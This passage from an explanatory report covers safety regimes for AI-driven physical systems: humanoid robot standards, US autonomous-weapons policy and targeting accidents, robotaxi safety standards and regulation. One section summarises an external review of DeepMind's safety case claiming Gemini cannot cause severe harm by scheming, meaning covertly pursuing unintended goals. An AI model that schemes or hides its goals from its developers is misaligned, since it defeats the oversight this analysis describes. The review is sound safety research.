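Agility Robotics then put a safety controller inside the robot and introduced a Category 1 stop, which it describes as keeping the motors powered while the machine slows down and cutting power only afterwards. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that this lets Digit stop without falling. This kind of stop cannot help if the fault is in a leg motor or the balancing software. It also takes time. If a humanoid needed one second to stop instead of 0.3, the minimum separation in the earlier example would rise to about 2.7 metres,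 even before allowing for a fall.

Agility still kept these robots behind barriers, but its newest model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and that it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting down is sensible because a seated robot has less far to fall. But the robot has to detect people first, and a detector that misses a crouching worker is as dangerous here as in the van depot. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, but this is weak evidence about Digit 5 because the earlier models worked behind barriers.

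No published ISO standard yet covers factory robots that balance actively. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

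The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It is a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change the requirements. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication in about mid-2028. A second part will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace.

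China has proposed a similar deadline. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write standards for safety, testing, interfaces and ethics by 2028.

ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots in homes and shops, ISO is revising ISO 13482, and the new version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is now a final draft awaiting approval. ISO 13482 would cover a humanoid that carries hot pans around a family kitchen, even if a factory had bought the same model under ISO 25785-1.

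## What guards against unintended deaths from AI in weapons and targeting?

A weapon exists to injure people, so its designers cannot make it safe by limiting its force, as they can with a factory robot. They have to keep it from killing the wrong people. The US military calls this failure an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Civilian deaths near a legitimate target count only if they exceed what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so a strike can kill civilians, as its planners expected, without being an unintended engagement.

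### Who selects the target

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected, though it may steer itself towards them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders could lift that restriction without changing the hardware.

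Defensive systems shoot down missiles and aircraft that threaten a ship or a base. Many can fire automatically because an attack may leave only seconds to respond. An operator supervises and can stop them.

Decision-support systems search images and other intelligence and recommend targets, but they do not fire weapons, and a human formally decides whether to strike. The best-known example is Maven, from the American software company Palantir. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so software that only advises a human seems to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

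### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that phrase nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not contain it either. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon stated in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop. If so, that is the Pentagon's practice and not a rule in the directive.

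Instead, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 version nor the current one explains what level is appropriate. The vague wording allows a commander to exercise judgement in advance, by sending a munition to an area with enemy radars and few civilians, even if nobody approves the individual attack.

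Limits on time and area matter most for such weapons. Suppose a munition searches for radar vehicles and mistakes one civilian lorry in 10,000 for a target. If 200 lorries an hour pass through its search area, a half-hour search exposes 100 of them, and the chance that the munition attacks one is about 1%. A ten-hour search exposes 2,000 lorries, and the chance rises to 18%. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's approval before it continues. A munition that has lost its radio link has to break off, and its designers need to plan where it will come down.

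The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after changes to the software. Before the weapon is fielded, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. By the rule of three, testers who wanted to show that the munition mistakes no more than one lorry in 10,000 for a target would have to test it on about 30,000 lorries without a mistake, and an enemy might still disguise its radars as lorries afterwards.

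Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, whether its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
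- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and also select only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticises this exception and its lack of transparency. The Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. Congress has since passed a provision on waiver notification, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

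### The overdue revision

The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon's directives website still has the January 2023 text.

US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could compress testing and reduce human judgement. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published questions about the new directive, including how it would prevent friendly fire and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

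The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require human supervision, a way to stop each system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, giving engineers the kind of evidence they already have for cars. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

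The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut leaves the office without the staff to run the tests, even a strict testing rule would offer little protection.

### Legal review and safety grades

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

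The lawyers ask, among other things, whether users can aim the weapon at a specific military target. For a weapon with learned software, the answer depends on the engineers' test results and on where the military will use it. A recogniser that sometimes confuses lorries with radar vehicles might be acceptable over the open sea but not over a town. Retraining can also make the review out of date. The directive requires a new senior review only if the changes differ "substantially" from what the officials approved, and nobody can be sure beforehand how much retraining will change the system. States review their own weapons, and Article 36 does not oblige them to publish the results.

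Safety engineers look at the software itself. The directive invokes MIL-STD-882E, the military standard that grades software by how much control it has. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), who work on safety for the US Navy, explain in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* why weapons with learned software are difficult to certify. The strictest grade requires code analysis that includes testing whether each condition in a decision affects the outcome. A neural network has hardly any such conditions to test, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values. They conclude that developers probably could not complete the required work.

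They propose giving the learned software less control and adding redundant safeguards, so that it qualifies for the next grade down, which does not require code analysis.

They apply their method to two fictional robots that deliver hazardous packages to a single recipient. The robots follow satellite navigation until they are close, then a neural network that recognises the recipient takes over. Other people nearby look very similar from the side, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. The robots clearly resemble a guided missile. A second recogniser, built differently and able only to stop the delivery, could add redundancy. A program manager under pressure may prefer to count a human operator as the redundant safeguard, which is cheaper but works only if the operator can catch the error.

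### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer classifies the objects on its radar, and the system can either fire automatically or wait for an operator's permission. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence explained the loss in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado began its descent, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world.

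The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted challenge because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

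The person who decided to fire had almost no information except what the machine provided. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* that after the first accident Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person acted. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers readied. The people involved thought they were only preparing to shoot, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

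The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Two fatal errors is a very low rate by that measure. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in the war, so on these figures two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Real threats were so rare that even very rare false alarms made up a large share of the engagements.

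The British inquiry asked for classification criteria that matched the missiles Iraq actually had. The Defense Science Board called for better identification of friendly aircraft, more information sharing between units, and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* that the Army paid more attention to technical fixes than to training operators who could overrule the machine.

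Directive 3000.09 now requires displays that operators readily understand, clear feedback, and training in a system's limitations. Those rules address what went wrong in 2003. But a supervised system that defends a base against sudden missile attack is exempt from the senior review if it targets only equipment, which includes crewed aircraft.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

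The cause is much less certain. Press reports, citing US officials, attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public could not check these explanations against an official account. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

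Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Liang writes that earlier in the year Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Those safeguards would not obviously apply to a system in which a human decides.

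The companies' statements do not contradict the press reports. A human can make the final decision and still rely too much on a recommendation, and software can work as its makers intended while using information that is years old. Each of the reported causes calls for a different remedy. If the intelligence was outdated, the strike should have required a recent check of what the building was. If officers ignored warnings, a warning should have been able to halt the strike. If they relied too heavily on the software, they needed more time and a second source. Investigators would need to know when someone last checked the building, who received the warnings, and whether the software proposed the target or only displayed it.

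The missile itself may have worked perfectly. Directive 3000.09 mostly covers whether a weapon hits the target its operator selected, and it offers little protection if that target is a school.

### A thousand targets a day

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the checks may have taken longer. But half an hour isn't long to find recent images of a building, work out who uses it and estimate how many people are inside.

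A higher pace also produces more mistakes, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose that 1% of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. They will let through one wrong strike every four days at 50 strikes a day, and five every day at 1,000 strikes a day. To get back to the earlier rate, they would have to catch 97.5% of the errors. Unless the military added reviewers, they would have to do so in a twentieth of the time for each target.

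More time for review helps only if the reviewers have independent information. If the software and the reviewer both use a database that lists a school as a barracks, the reviewer can confirm the target in good faith. Automation bias makes this worse, but even a sceptical reviewer cannot see an error that is in all the available evidence. A useful rule would require recent confirmation from a source the software did not use, and would slow strikes when there are too few people to obtain it. Commanders will resist such a rule when a target is about to move or fire, but the delay usually matters much less for a fixed building.

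### Could autonomy save civilians?

Human soldiers also kill people by mistake. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation, published in 2016, found that the crew had confused the hospital with a building about 400 metres away. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on its list of protected sites. A simple program could have compared the coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second and blocked the attack.

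In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin (2010) argues that robots will behave better than people in war, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has reliably identified who is in front of it. Fear and anger do not distort its judgement, and it can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow. It could also report violations by the troops it works with.

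Without autonomous weapons, an army may also use cruder ones. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, the army may fall back on artillery, which can scatter shells across a neighbourhood. A munition that recognises tanks and aborts its attack if it doesn't find one could kill far fewer civilians. A White House memorandum similarly claims that military AI in general can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it offers no evidence.

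Opponents reply that recognising a tank is much easier than recognising a person who may lawfully be killed. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a legitimate target, and a farmer may carry a rifle. Telling such people from lawful targets requires understanding what they are trying to do, and the enemy has a strong incentive to confuse the software. Errors can also spread further than one frightened soldier's mistake, because every weapon with the same flawed recogniser may fail in the same village on the same day.

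Better accuracy does not guarantee fewer deaths. If a new system halves the civilian deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Such an increase is plausible when weapons are cheap and need no pilots, and software can find a thousand targets in a day.

Most of the arguments that AI could save civilians support machines that can stop an attack. A program that checks a list of protected sites, or a missile that turns away when it detects a school bus, can save lives without selecting a target. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to protect itself because it has no crew, but a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage. The jamming example is the best argument for letting weapons select targets, and it is most convincing for tanks, ships and radars in places with few civilians. For attacks on people in towns, nobody has published anything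 like Waymo's crash record, with errors compared against a fair human benchmark, so the claim that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes there remains unproven.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that a group of government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will then decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

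Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were written without machines that choose targets in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law is sufficient and raised procedural objections. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so the majority could not overrule the two countries.

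Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to talk "for the 14th year". Activists quoted in the article believe that armed drones have already struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, but not yet on a large scale.

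Russia is right that attacking a school full of children is already illegal, with or without AI. The law of war prohibits that result but does not specify how long a munition may search for a target or how often it may mistake a lorry for a radar. A treaty could add such limits. It would do less to restrict decision-support software, because the United Nations' guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If a person approved the strike on Minab, the strike would fall outside that description.

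The experts will also have to agree on what human control means. The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, compares the current standards. Britain's is "appropriate human oversight", NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Any of these phrases could mean that a person must approve every target, or that a commander may approve an area and a time and leave the rest to the weapon.

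## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

Under the law of war, commanders may carry out some attacks that they expect to kill civilians. Civilian regulators face a milder problem, but they also have to accept some deaths. A machine that millions of people encounter every day will eventually kill one of them, and a rule that allowed no deaths would ban every car, with or without a human driver. Somebody therefore has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and somebody has to decide whether a particular system stays within that limit.

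### Four standards and one fleet

The table compares deaths per 100 million miles for a hypothetical fleet of robotaxis and for human drivers on the same streets. The fleet has 2,000 cars that together drive 100 million miles a year. All the figures are invented.

| | People in cars | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human drivers | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Careful human drivers | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
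| The robotaxi fleet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The fleet passes if the cars only have to be safer than the average human driver, because its total is a third lower. Companies favour this standard, and Waymo's published results use a version of it. But the average includes drunk drivers, and the total doesn't show that the fleet kills pedestrians two-thirds more often than human drivers do.

The fleet fails the standard in British law, which requires the cars to be as safe as a careful human driver. Nobody has good statistics on careful drivers, so assessors have to ask what one would do in a particular situation, such as passing a school at the start of the day. For example, an earlier United Nations (UN) regulation on automated lane keeping uses a model driver who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after noticing a danger.

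The car industry's standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. The definition sets no numerical limit, so two regulators could disagree about whether the same fleet is safe enough. The advantage of this standard is that a good average safety record cannot excuse a particular defect. For example, Waymo had to recall its cars for passing stopped school buses even though they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

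British safety law generally requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose thermal cameras would reduce the fleet's pedestrian deaths from 0.5 to 0.3 a year, cost $2,000 per car and last five years. They would prevent one death for $4 million. If officials value preventing a death at $10 million, the fleet fails the standard until the company installs the cameras. If the cameras cost $100,000 per car, preventing that death would cost $200 million. The company could then probably refuse to install them, and the fleet could meet the standard even if it killed pedestrians more often than human drivers do.

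Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses rough limits on individual risk. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In a city of a million people, the fleet's 0.5 pedestrian deaths a year amount to a risk of 1 in 2 million for each resident. Ten such fleets would raise it to 1 in 200,000 without any car driving worse, so this kind of limit is a poor measure of how well the cars drive.

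### Early deployment and who bears the risk

Supporters of early deployment argue that waiting for a nearly perfect car leads to more deaths. Kalra and Groves, two RAND researchers, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Suppose robotaxis like the invented fleet replaced 100 billion miles of human driving a year. Human drivers would kill 1,200 people over that distance and the robotaxis 800, a difference of 400 deaths a year. Delaying the robotaxis for three years to develop a better version would therefore lead to 1,200 more deaths. The cars may also improve faster once they are on the road, because engineers learn from the situations the cars encounter.

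The objection is that although 600 fewer people in cars would die each year, 200 more pedestrians would. Passengers choose the risk and benefit from the ride, and the company earns the fare, but the pedestrians never agreed to the added risk. Many of them also travel by car, so over a lifetime they might gain more safety as passengers than they lose on foot. That argument fails for a child who walks to school, or for someone who can't afford robotaxis and rarely travels by car.

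The company also has options between launching everywhere now and waiting, which people who argue for early deployment tend to overlook. It could start on roads with few pedestrians, or fit the $2,000 cameras first. The cameras would bring pedestrian deaths down to the human average and the total to 0.6. A rule that no group may be worse off than with human drivers would then delay the fleet by months rather than years. A badly handled early crash can also set the technology back, as Cruise's did.

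### What a safety case contains

None of these standards helps much on launch day if regulators have to count deaths to apply them. By a rough calculation, distinguishing a death rate of 0.8 from one of 1.2 with 95% confidence would take 2 to 3 billion miles, which the hypothetical fleet would need 20 to 30 years to drive. Regulators who want to decide earlier have to judge the reasons for believing the system is safe, and a safety case is a way of setting out those reasons.

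Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is the facts that support it, and the argument explains why those facts are enough. One small piece of a safety case for the robotaxis might look like this:

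- **Claim:** On streets with a limit of 20 miles per hour, wet or dry, the car stops before it reaches an adult who walks out from behind a parked vehicle at least 12 metres ahead.
- **Argument:** At 20 miles per hour the car travels 2.7 metres in the 0.3 seconds it needs to react. On a wet road it brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more, which takes up to another 8 metres. It therefore needs at most 10.7 metres and has 1.3 to spare.
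- **Evidence:** The developers measured the reaction time in 600 track runs with a moving dummy, by day and by night, and the car never hit it. They also measured the braking on wet asphalt.

Writing it out this way exposes the gaps. By the rule of three, 600 runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 200. The dummies were adults, so the evidence doesn't cover children. The claim doesn't cover someone who appears 8 metres ahead, so the safety case needs another claim about slowing down beside parked cars.

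The best-known guide to writing such a case for a vehicle without a human driver is UL 4600, a voluntary American standard from 2020. It lists what the safety case has to address, including hazards engineers tend to forget and arguments that tend to be wrong, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum death rate or prescribe a particular road test. The standard also requires developers to choose measurements that will show after launch whether their assumptions still hold. For the claim above, they could count how often the car takes longer than 0.3 seconds to react to a pedestrian.

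Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems have no clear standard of correct behaviour, so developers argue that the system is "no worse than baseline". The baseline may be a human practice or an older program that nobody certified. For example, a new sepsis alarm can be no worse than the one it replaces and still miss most patients with sepsis.

### The danger of proving yourself right

Nancy Leveson, who helped to develop STPA, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to signs that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

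Her main example was a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

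Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a finished design. They say this happens when developers write the case at the end. If developers start it during design and keep it up to date until they retire the system, they can still change the product when they find a gap in the argument. That is a good answer for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but a company in a hurry can write a biased safety case from the start.

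Reviewers can also counter the bias directly by listing "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument may be wrong, and by writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. This comes close to what Leveson recommends, and it works best when the reviewers do not depend on the product's success. There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, so people choose between them and other methods mostly on the basis of experience and disasters such as the Nimrod crash.

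### Matching the rigour to the worst harm

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what outsiders can find. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it was using internally. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and it cited as evidence a set of tests on which the model did badly.

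Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the document for three months. They praised its clarity but found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as a single incident with 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion.

The reviewers then asked how rigorous DeepMind's safety case needed to be. A system that could kill someone requires much stronger evidence than one that could only cause inconvenience, and DeepMind had published no analysis of which kind its system was. The reviewers did a rough analysis using the car industry's three ratings. Severity was high by definition, exposure could be high if staff used the model across Google's products, and controllability was uncertain. By those ratings, the safety case needed the kind of evidence that engineers demand for brakes, and a few tests on stand-in tasks fall well short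 of that.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything. They also cited a 2012 trading error at the firm Knight Capital that cost more than $460 million, though this falls short of their own threshold. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence about scheming. They are more relevant to unintended harm, because an AI system with the same access could make the same kind of mistake without any hidden goal.

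The review was limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether it meant the document as research or as the basis for a decision. They also couldn't tell which teams would use the model or for what. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a description of who will use it and for what. She proposes that developers define an operational design domain for every kind of AI system, as developers of driverless cars do.

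### American self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA writes the safety standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates vehicles that appear not to. Most of the standards concern equipment. The brake standard, for instance, covers how quickly a car can stop, but not whether its software brakes for a pedestrian. Some states also require permits. California requires one for driverless service and suspended Cruise's in October 2023, three weeks after the crash.

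A manufacturer whose design breaks a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the agency generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, applied in September 2025. Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026) reports that the company received approval for limited commercial service in July 2026.

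Tesla did not ask, and instead certified that the Cybercab, which also has no manual controls, meets every applicable standard. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a week after NHTSA opened an audit of that certification, it sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. The brake standard is an obvious problem because it requires a foot control.

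Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public cannot judge the answer. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public file contains only one sentence, which declares the entire answer confidential.

The Cybercab's missing brake pedal is weak evidence that the car is dangerous, because a pedal would protect nobody in a car that no human can drive, and NHTSA had proposed in June to drop the requirement for such vehicles. It is more worrying that Tesla could put passengers in the car before any federal official had examined its certification or its driving, whereas Zoox first had to make an argument about safety.

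NHTSA can still act before a crash. On 9 October it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is true, NHTSA could seek a recall before a car hits a child, but the cars would already have been speeding past schools.

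### Approval before use

In many other countries, an authority must check and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, a process called type approval. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules require manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case and a safety management system that covers the product's whole life. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check the management system and that test tools such as simulators must meet credibility criteria.

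The rules set no maximum death rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the drafting talks, the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a system whose dangerous situations nobody can list in advance, but it makes approval depend on the skill of the people who read the safety case. An authority with few software engineers may approve a case that a better-staffed one would reject, and countries that apply the UN's type-approval regulations generally accept each other's approvals.

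The United States voted for the global version of the rules, but Covington notes that they won't have legal force there unless NHTSA writes its own regulation.

Britain will add a second check under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself on public roads. The principles that guide this decision must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The invented fleet would probably miss the first aim but might meet the second. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and officials can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from them can be a crime. The Act does not yet apply in full. In June 2025 the government promised small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and the complete system in the second half of 2027.

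### European duties for AI and machinery

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight and assess each system before selling it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation.

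Even then, providers often assess their own systems. Most stand-alone high-risk systems will need no outside approval, but many medical devices already need it under older law.

The amendment also removed machinery, including factory robots, from the AI Act's direct scope. The European Commission will instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, as a British government memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly explains. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that it has no harmonised standards on AI yet, so manufacturers will have to meet its general safety requirements without detailed guidance.

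Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess six categories. The European Parliament's summary describes one of these as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A detector that stops a robot when someone comes near clearly belongs in this category if it keeps learning, but may not if it stopped learning before the sale, since the wording is open to argument. A language model that decides where a household robot puts down a pan of hot oil could make a mistake that kills a child, but it probably falls outside the category because its job is to plan the task.

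### What each regime can stop in time

| Regime | Before the public meets the system | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | Designs that need an exemption, if the manufacturer asks for one | Bad driving and false certification, through investigations, recalls and penalties |
| UN type approval | Cars without a convincing safety case or a sound safety management system | Faults the authority missed, through monitoring and reports |
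| British authorisation (planned for 2027) | Cars that officials do not expect to match a careful human driver | Unsafe cars, by suspending or withdrawing the authorisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Mostly what the provider finds; an outside body checks some products | Dangerous systems, which authorities can order off the market |
| EU machinery rules (from January 2027) | Learned safety components that fail an outside check | Other dangerous machines, through inspections and withdrawals |

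Under the American federal rules, Tesla or any other company could launch the invented fleet, despite its danger to pedestrians, without telling anyone how often it expected the vehicles to hit them. Investigators might spot a pattern in individual crashes, but it would take decades to prove from the death count alone that pedestrians were worse off. A British or UN reviewer, by contrast, could ask for a separate claim about pedestrians and refuse approval if the evidence for it was poor.

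Approval before use protects people much less from faults introduced later. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came with a software update after the service had been running for years. An authority could have caught it before release only by reviewing that update. But a company that changes its software every few weeks will press to release most updates without review. For those updates, the public depends on the company's own tests and on how quickly someone can halt the fleet.

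## When does the law treat a harm by AI as foreseeable?

If a company's tests miss a danger and somebody gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the company should have foreseen the danger. People who sue for negligence can generally be compensated only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. This matters for AI because developers often can't predict what a learned system will do, even though they can predict the kinds of harm it might cause.

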